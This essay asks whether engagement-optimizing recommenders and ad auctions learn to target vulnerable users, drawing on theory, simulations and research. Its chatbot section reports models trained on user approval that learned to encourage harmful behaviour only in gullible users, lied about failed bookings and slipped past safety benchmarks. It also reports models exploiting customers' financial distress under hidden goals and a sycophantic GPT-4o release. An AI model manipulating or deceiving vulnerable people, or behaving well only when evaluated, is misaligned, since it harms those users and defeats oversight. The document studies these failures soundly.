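# Do engagement-optimizing recommenders learn to target user vulnerabilities that nobody specified?

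## The question, and how feeds and ad systems choose what to show

A recommender is a learned system that chooses which posts, videos or advertisements each user of a platform sees. Recommenders run large social media feeds and place the ads between posts. Companies train them to predict or raise engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes and return visits. Critics have long worried that such a system may also learn to concentrate harmful content on the people least able to cope with it, such as betting ads on compulsive gamblers or dieting videos on people with eating disorders. Emergent targeting is a concentration of this kind that the system learned from data and nobody requested.

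In the 2017 talk *We're building a dystopia just to make people click on ads*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave the example of a company selling plane tickets to Las Vegas. In the past, the company would have guessed at likely buyers, perhaps men between 25 and 35, people with a high credit card limit, or retired couples. A machine-learning system instead learns from purchase records what past buyers had in common and uses that to score new people. Tufekci asked what would happen if tickets sold most easily to people with bipolar disorder who were about to enter a manic phase, when some people overspend or gamble compulsively. The company and its programmers would have no way of noticing.

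Tufekci presented this as a hypothetical, introducing it with "What if", and named no ad system that had done it. The talk's only support is an anecdote about a computer scientist who had predicted mania from social media posts and felt unable to publish the result. Being able to predict mania from posts does not show that an ad system does so. The plausibility of the Las Vegas story depends first on how these systems work.

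### From logged behaviour to a ranked feed

LinkedIn's feed is a useful example because its engineers have described it in detail. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava et al., 2026) describes the model that orders posts for the site's 1.2 billion members. The model starts from a log of up to 1,000 recent posts that appeared on each member's screen. For each post, the log records whether the member stayed on it, liked it, commented, shared it or scrolled past.

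The model converts this log into embeddings, each a list of numbers that summarises one item or user. Nobody decides what the numbers stand for. Training adjusts them to make the predictions more accurate, so if an unrecorded trait helps predict what users will do, the numbers may come to carry information about it.

From the member's history the model then estimates, for each of several hundred candidate posts, how probable each kind of action is. LinkedIn's two main targets are "long dwell", which means staying on a post beyond a set time, and a contribution, which means a like, comment or share. A weighted sum of these probabilities gives each post a score, and the scores give the order of the feed, subject to some business rules at the end. The documentation that X (2026) released with the code of its For You feed states the same step as a formula:

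score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The sum includes fifteen kinds of action. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so a post that a user would probably report is ranked lower. Content that a user cannot stop looking at still moves up the ranking if the user never reports it.

In the last step, LinkedIn updates its ranking models every day on newly logged interactions, so members' responses to yesterday's feed become training data for the model that ranks the next one. In a live experiment, the new ranker raised time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52% over its predecessor. These are LinkedIn's key measures for the feed, and neither distinguishes time members were glad to spend from time they regret.

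Older rankers relied heavily on features that engineers wrote by hand, such as counts of how often a user had liked a given author. Hertel and colleagues dropped about 80% of theirs with no loss of accuracy, and X reports removing all of its own. With fewer hand-written features, there are fewer places where an engineer might have specified anything about gamblers or dieters, and fewer places where an outsider could look for it. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann calls X's release less transparent than one might assume, because earlier code showed the company's preferences openly, whereas a learned model now controls the selection.

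Some platforms list their inputs. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public description from June 2026, includes among its signals the number of seconds a user viewed each post, by topic. A high number for weight-loss videos could come from someone who lingers on them because of an eating disorder or from a nutrition student.

### The ad auction

Advertisers pay to show ads, and they share the choice of who sees them with the platform. The advertiser chooses who is eligible to see an ad, which is called ad targeting. The platform then chooses which of those users actually see it, which is called ad delivery. In Facebook's explainer, which Social Media Today reproduced in part, advertisers first select an audience by age, gender, past actions or an uploaded customer list, and an auction then determines which of the eligible ads each person gets.

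Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the rule. Each time a user could see an ad, every ad aimed at that user competes on its total value:

total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click, buy or sign up. The quality score is based on the ad's content and feedback from users who hid or reported it. Advertisers generally set a budget and let the platform bid for them, so Meta's models determine all three terms.

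In a made-up example of this multiplication, a betting company bids $50 for a new depositor, a shoe shop bids $20 for a sale, and the two ads have equal quality scores. For a user with a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a deposit and a 1 in 1,000 chance of buying shoes, the betting ad contributes half a cent and the shoe ad wins with two cents. For another user, the chance of a deposit is 1 in 500, so the betting ad contributes ten cents and wins easily. Both users were in the target audience. The betting company didn't single out the second user, and the formula doesn't include the reason that person is twenty times more likely to deposit.

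The estimate also draws on behaviour outside the platform. According to Facebook's explainer, this includes website visits, purchases and app installations that businesses report through its tools, and delivery improves as more reports come in. A betting company that reports customers' deposits therefore supplies the examples from which the model learns who deposits. *TAGR* (2026) describes a similar loop at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Kuaishou's live-stream ad system continually retrains on logged user responses, while a second model estimates the engagement and commercial value of candidate ads.

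Delivery skew is a difference in make-up between the audience eligible to see an ad and the audience that sees it. Ad systems are designed to produce some skew. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), four of the five employed by Meta, describe it as intentional that competing versions of a campaign reach different people. They also report that Meta's ad ranking uses a user embedding of 72 numbers, which encodes most of the information about a person that is relevant to ad targeting. An ad can therefore reach a disproportionate number of vulnerable people even if the advertiser didn't target them.

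### What "nobody specified" covers

A vulnerability is a lasting trait or passing state that makes some content more likely to harm a person, or makes the person less able to resist it. *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl, 2023) gives a similar definition that emphasizes autonomy, under which people are vulnerable if permanent or momentary psychological characteristics make it particularly hard for them to choose freely with the consequences in mind. The paper pairs conditions with the settings in which they matter, for example low impulse control with in-game purchases, sadness with shopping to compensate, and the risk-taking of bipolar disorder with online gambling. The setting matters because the same trait may be harmless elsewhere, as when someone with an appetite for risk browses a feed of recipes.

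Temporary states deserve as much attention as lasting traits, because a ranker that takes a user's latest actions as input can change its predictions as the person's mood changes, even if the data contains no diagnosis.

Saying that nobody specified a vulnerability means, among other things, that the data contain no label for it. Strümke and colleagues point out that no single behaviour is uniquely linked to low impulse control, so a model could respond to that trait only through proxies, which are recorded signals that stand in for it. They describe the vulnerable state as becoming "entangled" with the optimisation target. For example, depressed users may engage more with hopeless or sad posts, so the system shows them more of these posts, and their condition may worsen. The same procedure shows increasingly specific taco recipes to someone who likes tacos.

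The second denial concerns the advertiser, who named a broad audience and a desired outcome but gave no instruction to seek out vulnerable people. The third concerns the engineers, who did not intend the result. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses how a system may influence people in ways its designers neither planned nor wanted. It distinguishes an incentive, which exists when some behaviour would raise the system's reward in training, from the system's actual behaviour. A system may not pursue an incentive if it has limited data or insufficient training. Showing that a platform optimises engagement is therefore not enough to prove emergent targeting.

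Some similar cases fall outside this question. For example, Strümke and colleagues recount press reports of a leaked Facebook document describing models that identified users as young as 14 who felt "worthless" or "insecure". This case doesn't count, however the company used the models, because someone had decided to look for the vulnerability.

Side effects that a company knows about and leaves in place are a borderline case. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission objected, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach of Digital Services Act*, that the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image, and that this can especially harm minors and vulnerable adults. The finding is provisional, and TikTok may contest it. According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin,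 2026), TikTok's own risk assessments had already identified some of the issues, and an internal review reportedly showed that the company left a control group of about 10% of users without changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. This suggests that people at TikTok knew of the risk, but it isn't evidence that anyone there wanted the harm, because control groups are an ordinary way to test a feature.

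In such a case the pattern may have emerged from training, but somebody who knows about it has decided to leave it in place. Philosophers disagree about what to call that. Carroll and colleagues cite one account on which a person who has an aim and is reckless about the means counts as a manipulator, even without being aware of manipulating anyone. Tufekci would set the issue aside, because she thinks the business model is what matters, whatever the people running the companies intend. The pattern still counts as emergent because of how it arose, but the fact that somebody knew about it matters a good deal in deciding who should answer for it.

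### Five claims of rising strength

Someone who says that "the algorithm targets vulnerable people" may mean any of the following.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal exposure | Vulnerable people see more of the harmful content than others do | Records of what both groups saw |
| Inequality caused by the algorithm | Ranking or delivery adds to the gap, beyond what users sought out and advertisers targeted | An experiment that varies the ranking and holds those choices fixed |
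| Response to a proxy | The system raises exposure because of a signal that tracks the vulnerability | A test that changes the signal alone, and data tying the signal to the vulnerability |
| Exploitation | The platform gains engagement or revenue because of the vulnerability, at the user's expense | Outcome data showing that the gain depended on the vulnerability and that the user lost by it |
| Creation of the vulnerability | The recommender makes people vulnerable who were not so before | Measurements before and after, compared with people randomly given a different feed |

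Unequal exposure does not show that a system is responding to a vulnerability, though public argument tends to treat it as if it does. People with eating disorders may choose to follow dieting accounts, which produces unequal exposure even if the ranking does nothing to cause it. An auction can also produce unequal exposure without using a proxy for vulnerability: if other advertisers bid heavily for one group's attention, a cheap ad will be shown to everyone else. Even a response to a proxy need not be exploitation, because the signals that lead a betting ad to people in financial trouble could lead an ad for free debt advice to the same people.

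Creating a vulnerability is somewhat different from targeting an existing one, because the user doesn't need to have one at the outset. Recommenders have done this in simulations. For example, the system in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) learned to polarise its simulated users, though simulated users are very different from people.

### A gambler who clicks on betting ads

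Exploitation is the hardest of these claims to establish because it can always also be described as interest matching, which means showing people more of what they engaged with, whatever their reason for engaging. Suppose two people click on the same betting ads equally often. One is a football fan who bets a little at weekends, and the other has a gambling disorder and is running through their savings. If the log records only clicks, the model makes the same predictions for both, and both get more betting ads. The platform could fairly say that it treated them the same.

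The reply is right that the software matches ads to interests, but this can still be exploitation, because the definition above doesn't require the platform to know about the disorder. It requires that the platform gain because of the disorder and that the gambler lose. Both conditions hold if the gambler would click far less without the disorder and the ads lead to losses that would not otherwise have happened.

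By this standard, any shop that sells wine to an alcoholic is perhaps also an exploiter, in a weak sense, but a feed differs in degree. Tufekci's comparison with the sweets at a supermarket checkout illustrates the difference. The checkout display is the same for everyone and limited by the space beside the till, whereas a feed adjusts to one person, and each click can raise the number of betting ads that follow.

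The condition about loss can be hard to meet. Under one measure of harm that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. A gambler who would have opened the betting app that evening anyway may lose nothing by seeing the ad. Click records can't show whether the ad left gamblers worse off, but a comparison with similar gamblers who were randomly not shown the ads could.

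Some observations would still distinguish the gambler from the fan. The gambler might get more betting ads despite equal clicks, because the model also uses late-night sessions or repeated deposits. This is plausible when the advertiser pays for deposits, since someone who deposits every night supplies many more successful examples than someone who deposits once a month. Betting ads might also arrive before the person has clicked on any. Tufekci's traveller is in this position, because the system has no record of the traveller's interest in Las Vegas and can use only a resemblance to earlier buyers.

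Or the gambler might try to stop the ads and fail. The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok's algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026) reports the Commission's preliminary view that TikTok's feed gave more weight to viewing time than to a user's choice to see less of something. Suppose an ad system did the same, and the gambler pressed "not interested" on every betting ad but still paused over each one. The system would then choose ads based more on the pauses, which the disorder drives, than on the "not interested" presses, which are the gambler's attempt to resist it.

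## Theory and simulated training: when an optimizer finds the vulnerable users

An ad system can pick out compulsive gamblers from a record of clicks alone, and a made-up example shows how few clicks this takes. Suppose that 2% of a platform's users gamble compulsively and click on 20% of the betting ads they see, while everyone else clicks on 2% of them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that someone who has just clicked is a compulsive gambler:

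P(compulsive | click) = (0.02 × 0.20) / (0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.02) = 0.0040 / 0.0236 ≈ 17%

A compulsive gambler is ten times as likely to click as anyone else, so each click multiplies the odds that the user is a compulsive gambler by ten. The odds are 1 to 49 at the start, 10 to 49 after one click, 100 to 49 after two and 1,000 to 49 after three.

The ad auction uses the predicted click rate rather than these odds. That rate is an average of 20% and 2%, weighted by how likely the user is to belong to each group.

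| Clicks in a row | Probability of compulsion | Predicted click rate for the next betting ad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2.36% |
| 1 | 17% | 5.05% |
| 2 | 67% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 95% | 19.2% |

If a shoe ad that every user clicks 5% of the time competes for the same slot with an equal bid and quality score, the auction formula picks the ad with the higher predicted click rate. For a new user, that is the shoe ad. After a single click, it is the betting ad, whose predicted rate is now 5.05%.

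The system can get the right-hand column by counting, without Bayes' rule or a label for compulsive gamblers. If a million people see one betting ad, 23,600 click on it, of whom 4,000 are compulsive gamblers. If those 23,600 see a second betting ad, 1,192 click again, which is 5.05%. A model that learns to predict clicks from past clicks will tend towards this figure because any other figure gives larger errors.

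By the same count, the sorting is rough at first. After one click, 83% of the users for whom the system now ranks the betting ad highest are not compulsive gamblers, and 16,000 of the 20,000 compulsive gamblers haven't clicked yet. Still, compulsive gamblers make up 17% of this group, compared with 2% of all users.

### What the example assumes

For every new user, the betting ad's predicted click rate of 2.36% is lower than the shoe ad's, so a system that always showed the ad with the higher prediction would never show the betting ad or learn who likes to bet. The example works only if the platform sometimes shows ads to test how users respond, or if the betting company outbids the shoe shop at the start. Later, if the shoe shop bids twice as much as the betting company, the betting ad needs a predicted click rate above 10% to be shown, which takes two clicks.

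The table also assumes that the clicks come in a row. Each ignored ad multiplies the odds of compulsion by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82. One click followed by one ignored ad brings the predicted rate down to 4.6%, and the recommender goes back to the shoe ad. A compulsive gambler is expected to click on two of the first ten betting ads, which gives an estimated 29% probability of compulsion and a predicted rate of 7.2%. With four clicks in twenty, the probability is 89%. The evidence therefore builds up under realistic behaviour, but more slowly than the table suggests, and more slowly still if the clicks have a common cause, such as a cup final that has everyone betting for a week.

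The most important assumption is that only compulsive gamblers click often. If another 10% of users are keen sports fans who also click 20% of the time but gamble without harm, three clicks in a row give a 16.5% probability of compulsion. No number of clicks can raise it above one in six, because fans and compulsive gamblers click alike. Yet the betting ad's predicted click rate after one click is 12.4%, higher than before. The system then matches interests very well but hardly detects compulsion. Telling the two groups apart would take a signal other than clicks, such as repeated deposits.

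### When clicks are a poor guide to what people want

People who keep clicking may not be getting what they want, though a platform could argue that they are. That argument infers people's wishes from their choices, which economists call revealed preference. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform that relies on this inference to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

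Their model divides each user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead and weighs the session against other uses of the time, and in the model its preferences represent what the user really wants. After each item, system 1 is hooked with probability p, in which case the user moves on to the next item automatically. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items have no value to it.

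As a hypothetical example, suppose q is 0.9, so that system 2 wants ten items on average. Suppose also that each of these is worth 2 units and the time spent on any item is worth 1 unit. A user without a system 1 consumes ten items and gains 10 units. System 1 adds an average of p/(1−p) unwanted items after the wanted ones. If p is 0.9, that is nine more items, and the net gain falls to 20 − 19 = 1 unit. Engagement nearly doubles, but the user loses nine tenths of the benefit. If the platform's content pushes p above about 0.91, the net gain becomes negative and system 2 stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

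The problem isn't visible in the log, because a user whom nothing hooks and whose system 2 wants 19 items has sessions of the same average length and gains 19 units from each. Under the formula, raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half an item to the average session, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds five. A system that searches for longer sessions therefore gains most from people who are already easy to hook, at least until they quit.

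The platform in this model is trying to make its users happy, so the failure doesn't depend on greed. For some kinds of content, more engagement does mean more benefit. The model's weak point is the assumption that a user's reflective self is the real one. Someone who enjoys an evening of idle scrolling might dispute that, but it is harder to dispute in the case of a gambler who has tried several times to stop.

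Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, simulated a similarly divided user together with a recommender that adapts. One part of the user learns habits from past rewards. The other plans ahead using an internal model of the world, and a weight β sets how much the planning part counts:

value of an action = β × planned value + (1 − β) × habitual value

The recommender is a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that tries several options and increasingly picks the one that has produced the best results. It learned from whether users accepted or rejected what it offered. In the most detailed version, it chose among four kinds of content. Across 900 runs for each setting, it found the kind that rewarded users most, which drew them towards addictive use. More users escaped when β was higher. Many more became addicted when the researchers hid the healthy state from the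 simulated users by setting the probability of reaching it to zero.

The simulation counts users as addicted whenever they fail to follow the best available policy, which is much broader than a clinical definition. Although the paper's subtitle mentions approaches for "addiction-aware" recommenders, Bolis and colleagues did not compare an ordinary recommender with one built to prevent addiction. They also did not test whether the recommender treated habit-driven users differently from planners. Their results show that one kind of recommender harmed some users more than others, but don't show that it targeted them.

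Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that learning systems favour people's impulsive side because fast, emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent than considered judgments. This makes them easier to predict, so a model that learns from behaviour will learn them best. Retraining on people's reactions to the feed then strengthens the pattern. Lerman calls the result functional misalignment, meaning that the system does what it was designed to do, but this differs from what users want or need.

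Lerman applies the argument to eating disorders. People tend to pay attention to and copy those with high status. Pictures of idealised bodies provoke envy and hold attention, so the feed supplies more of them, and constant comparison makes viewers more dissatisfied with their own bodies, a known risk factor for eating disorders. Lerman proposes this mechanism without new data and notes that researchers still disagree about whether social media causes poor mental health. The argument also starts from a tendency that nearly everyone shares, so on its own it predicts that everyone will see more idealised bodies. The feed would show more of them to people at risk of an eating disorder only if those people reacted more strongly or more often than others.

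### Predicting the next click and changing the user

All of this can happen in a system that only predicts the next response. A system that plans over many sessions can also change the user. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender can become more accurate either by making better predictions or by making its audience easier to predict. They describe the incentive to change the audience as hidden from a short-sighted learner, which should have no reason to pursue it because it gets no credit for later effects.

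They tested whether a change in the training method could reveal it. In one test, a learner played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more in the current round but one point less in the next. A learner that counts only the current round should defect, and ordinary training produced learners that did.

The researchers then added population-based training, in which many copies of a learner train side by side and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. With large populations, the learners often learned to cooperate, giving up reward now for reward later. Each copy was still trained only on immediate reward, but the selection among copies favored those that earned the delayed reward. A simpler method without this selection also led to cooperation in three of five runs, because a learner's current move tends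 to resemble its last one, which made cooperation look better than it was.

In a toy news recommender, showing an article made users more interested in its topic and changed how likely they were to come back. Recommenders produced by population-based training became accurate sooner and changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Once accuracy passed 60%, they caused more change than ordinary recommenders of equal accuracy. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to cause such changes by rotating learners among separate copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but failed in the news recommender.

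The researchers built the effect of articles on users into the simulation, so the result shows only that the training method determines how much a system uses such an effect. This may still apply to real platforms. A company that runs several rankers for a few weeks and keeps the one with the best retention is selecting on delayed effects, even if each ranker learns only to predict the next click.

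*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* defines tampering as learnable if a system could raise its long-run reward by changing users' preferences. The system exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have led it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Researchers can make that comparison in a simulation but not on a live platform.

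The polarising system in that paper made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing each time among left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the other kinds. Seeing right-wing articles made this user more likely to click on left-wing ones later, up to a limit of 75%. The system learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the sequence finding out which way the user leaned. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, which got few clicks, and then it switched to the user's own side to gain the extra clicks. It did this with every simulated user except the centrist. The training algorithm provably finds the best strategy given enough time, so the result shows which strategy gets the most clicks in that small simulation. Large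 commercial systems may never find such a strategy.

Simulated users of this kind also respond passively to whatever they get. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, modelled people who hold back clicks to protect themselves. Each user's opinion, between −1 and +1, moves towards the content after a click and drifts back towards its starting point when the user abstains. A user who starts at −1 and always clicks on recommended content at +1 settles at about +0.14 if the starting opinion and the latest opinion each have a weight of 0.3 in every update. Under the same conditions, a user who clicks less and less returns to −1, and one who cuts back whenever the drift passes a chosen limit keeps it within that limit.

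This defence requires the user to notice the change and then stop clicking, and a compulsion makes stopping difficult. Restraint might therefore protect most users but leave the most vulnerable behaving as passively as users in the older models.

Finding users who are already vulnerable is easier than changing users. It requires only the profiling from the first quarter of the tampering strategy, which predicting the next click already involves.

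### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

The clearest laboratory case of emergent targeting comes from a chatbot. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta language model that had already gone through safety training, and trained it to win approval from simulated users.

The training method was Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single replies marked good or bad, like the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a chat app. In each round, the current model held conversations with simulated users, and a second language model, playing the user, rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers trained the model on the top sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones, then collected new conversations with the updated model.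 They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

There were four environments, with about 130,000 different opening situations in total. At first, all simulated users gave feedback that harmful replies could win.

| Environment | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user is drawn to something harmful, such as gambling, drinking or theft, and wants encouragement | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
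| Booking-assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Report a successful booking, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Action-advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political-questions | A user's question gives away their political leaning | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had behaved well in almost all of these situations. In one therapy-talk example, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was considering selling the pharmacy's medication to pay for tickets. The trained model praised the plan and explained how to keep anyone from noticing. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful under this training.

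But most people would not approve of a therapist encouraging an addiction, so the researchers split the therapy-talk users into a "gameable" group, who approved of such encouragement, and a group who did not. Each conversation began with a short profile of the user, presented as the chatbot's memory. The language model that wrote the profiles had instructions to give gameable users traits suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot therapist. One profile described a man who tended to follow suggestions without questioning them. The other users' traits suggested independence.

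With only 2% of users in the gameable group, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to give nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Given two cases that differed only in the user's character traits, it encouraged one user's harmful behaviour and helped the other user. It learned this difference from the ratings alone, with no instruction to treat the groups differently.

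Such a small group is enough because the profile lets the model distinguish gameable users from the rest. It can encourage a gameable user without losing approval from the other 98%. Planning isn't needed either, because each therapy-talk conversation consisted of a single reply. When Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, they saw no clear increase in harm, which they attributed to unstable training.

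They then checked whether standard evaluations would detect the problem, using two tests of sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) and one of toxic language. Scores often changed little, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The model trained on a population with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. A model that misbehaves only with users whose profiles suggest gullibility will pass any test that doesn't include such users.

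Adding ordinary safety data to every round of training did little to reduce harm in therapy-talk, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve benchmark scores, so the model looked safer while it continued to encourage vulnerable users.

Filtering worked somewhat better. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions, including one that used the rejected replies as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, though no version was best everywhere. In booking-assistance, it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking at all, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. In therapy-talk, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but borderline ones got through, and the model still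 learned from them to encourage harmful habits.

When asked to write out its reasoning before replying, a trained model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence about why the model treats some users differently from others.

### Simulated users, written cues and a chatbot

Critics can fairly object that this experiment assumed much of what it needed to show. The gullible users were played by a language model whose instructions made it approve of harmful replies. The profile then identified who was gullible in words that a language model can read. The experiment also tested a chatbot that writes its own replies, whereas a feed chooses among existing posts.

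Williams and colleagues accept that parts of their set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. They aimed to show that targeting can emerge and did not estimate how often it does. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real people sometimes reward harmful replies. This seems likely enough, since people enjoy validation and often rate a reply before seeing its consequences. The team did not train on real users because of the cost and the ethical problems, but they point to another group's experiment, in which training on human feedback produced models that misled the people rating them.

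The researchers have a better answer on the written cues. In follow-up experiments, half of the users were gameable, and the profiles no longer mentioned gullibility. In one version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target users who liked red faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the original model more careful. In another version, both groups opened their conversations identically, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

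The colour experiment is probably the most relevant to ad delivery, because a favourite colour is a proxy with no meaning of its own. It is also relevant to another explanation of the main result, that language models already learned in their original training how to exploit a weakness someone mentions. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this ability in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. They gave 15 chat models a hidden instruction to steer customers towards an option that the model would not have recommended on its own. Customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" or "Money is not an issue for me right now".

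Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or financial strain to push the option. The instruction made the nine open models use a customer's situation to pressure them more often. This increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers short of money than for their matched controls, and 6.7 points larger for distressed customers than for theirs. Customers who said they didn't understand the product got slightly less of this pressure than their controls. One model, GPT-6.1-sol, hardly pursued the hidden goal.

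Jiang and colleagues set the goal in a prompt, so no model in their study learned it from engagement. The plain instruction named only the desired choice and did not mention distress, much as an advertiser might ask for sales and leave the rest to the platform. An existing skill of this kind could explain why a model responds to a profile that describes someone as gullible. It can't explain why a model would single out people who like red, so training on feedback must be able to create targeting from a correlation alone.

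The colour and no-cue experiments used a population in which half of the users were gameable, so they don't test what happens when gameable users are rare. If only 2% were gameable and there was no cue, a model would start with a 2% chance that any given user is gameable. If a harmful reply gains as much with a gameable user as it loses with anyone else, it raises the expected reward only once the probability that the user is gameable passes 50%. In the betting example, that takes two clicks in a row. A feed that has logged someone's behaviour for months could collect enough evidence to pass 50%, but a chatbot that sees a single message may never do so.

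Unlike a chatbot, a feed can't compose a reply to suit one person's weakness, and it depends on what posts and ads exist. But betting ads and dieting videos are plentiful, and the feed has far more behaviour to learn from. Williams and colleagues add that recommenders also commonly learn from live feedback or simulated users, under similar commercial incentives. Even so, many rankers learn to predict logged actions and aren't trained by rewarding whole replies. The experiment is good evidence that optimising for approval can produce targeting, but only evidence from a particular feed or ad system can show whether that system does it.

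### What real users reward

The assumption that some real people approve of harmful replies now has some support. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), whose lead authors work at Anthropic, used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe form appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user, and such signs tended to accompany a greater potential for distortion.

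In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. For example, users who sought validation of elaborate persecution theories sometimes got emphatic confirmation. Even a model that Anthropic describes as explicitly trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred a more distorting reply.

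The results from Sharma and colleagues show that a company training only on thumbs-ups would sometimes reward the kind of replies that the simulated gameable users rewarded. They do not show that Claude had learned to treat vulnerable people differently. People who press a rating button are also not typical users, and Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm because they could seldom see what users did afterwards.

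Meta has trained a chatbot on this kind of signal with real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a model to predict when a Meta AI user would add a heart (a "Love Reaction") to a reply, which happened for about one reply in 1,000. They then used these predictions as a training reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version that weighted hearts most heavily received 28% more of them.

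The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. That version also scored 16% lower on helpfulness. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%, because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation and the model had learned that farewells earn hearts. Han and colleagues found that the reward for hearts generally conflicted with the reward for safety, partly because users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even an appropriate one.

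The farewells clearly show a deployed system picking up a pattern nobody asked for. The evidence on vulnerability is much weaker. Someone who wants companionship from a chatbot may be lonely or may just be passing the time, and the test did not measure whether the extra hearts came from people who were worse off.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a more public failure. An April 2025 update to GPT‑4o in ChatGPT added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Offline tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in advance had liked it. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later.

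OpenAI believes several changes together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check, so the ratings were probably only part of the cause. The company did not report whether vulnerable users received more of the harmful replies than other users. As in the laboratory, the evaluations missed the problem and the approval ratings favoured it.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help with the potato-chip problem, because people usually regret a click only afterward. But a system rewarded for how people feel weeks later is also rewarded for changing what satisfies them, which is the incentive Krueger and colleagues wanted to keep hidden from the system.

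## What behavioural data reveal about health and addiction

Emergent targeting can happen only if the behaviour a platform records differs between people with a vulnerability and people without it. In the made-up betting example, clicks could not separate compulsive gamblers from keen sports fans, because both groups clicked alike. Researchers have tested how well real records separate people by comparing likes, posts and bets with survey answers and medical records.

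### Likes, posts and diagnoses

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, collected the Facebook likes of 58,466 American volunteers, about 170 per person, and used them to predict what the volunteers had said about themselves in profiles and surveys. For drinking, smoking and drug use, the model reached an AUC (area under the curve) of roughly 0.65 to 0.73. AUC is the probability that a model scores someone who has a trait higher than someone who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The survey only separated drinkers from non-drinkers, and half of the respondents drank, so we can learn little about addiction from the result.

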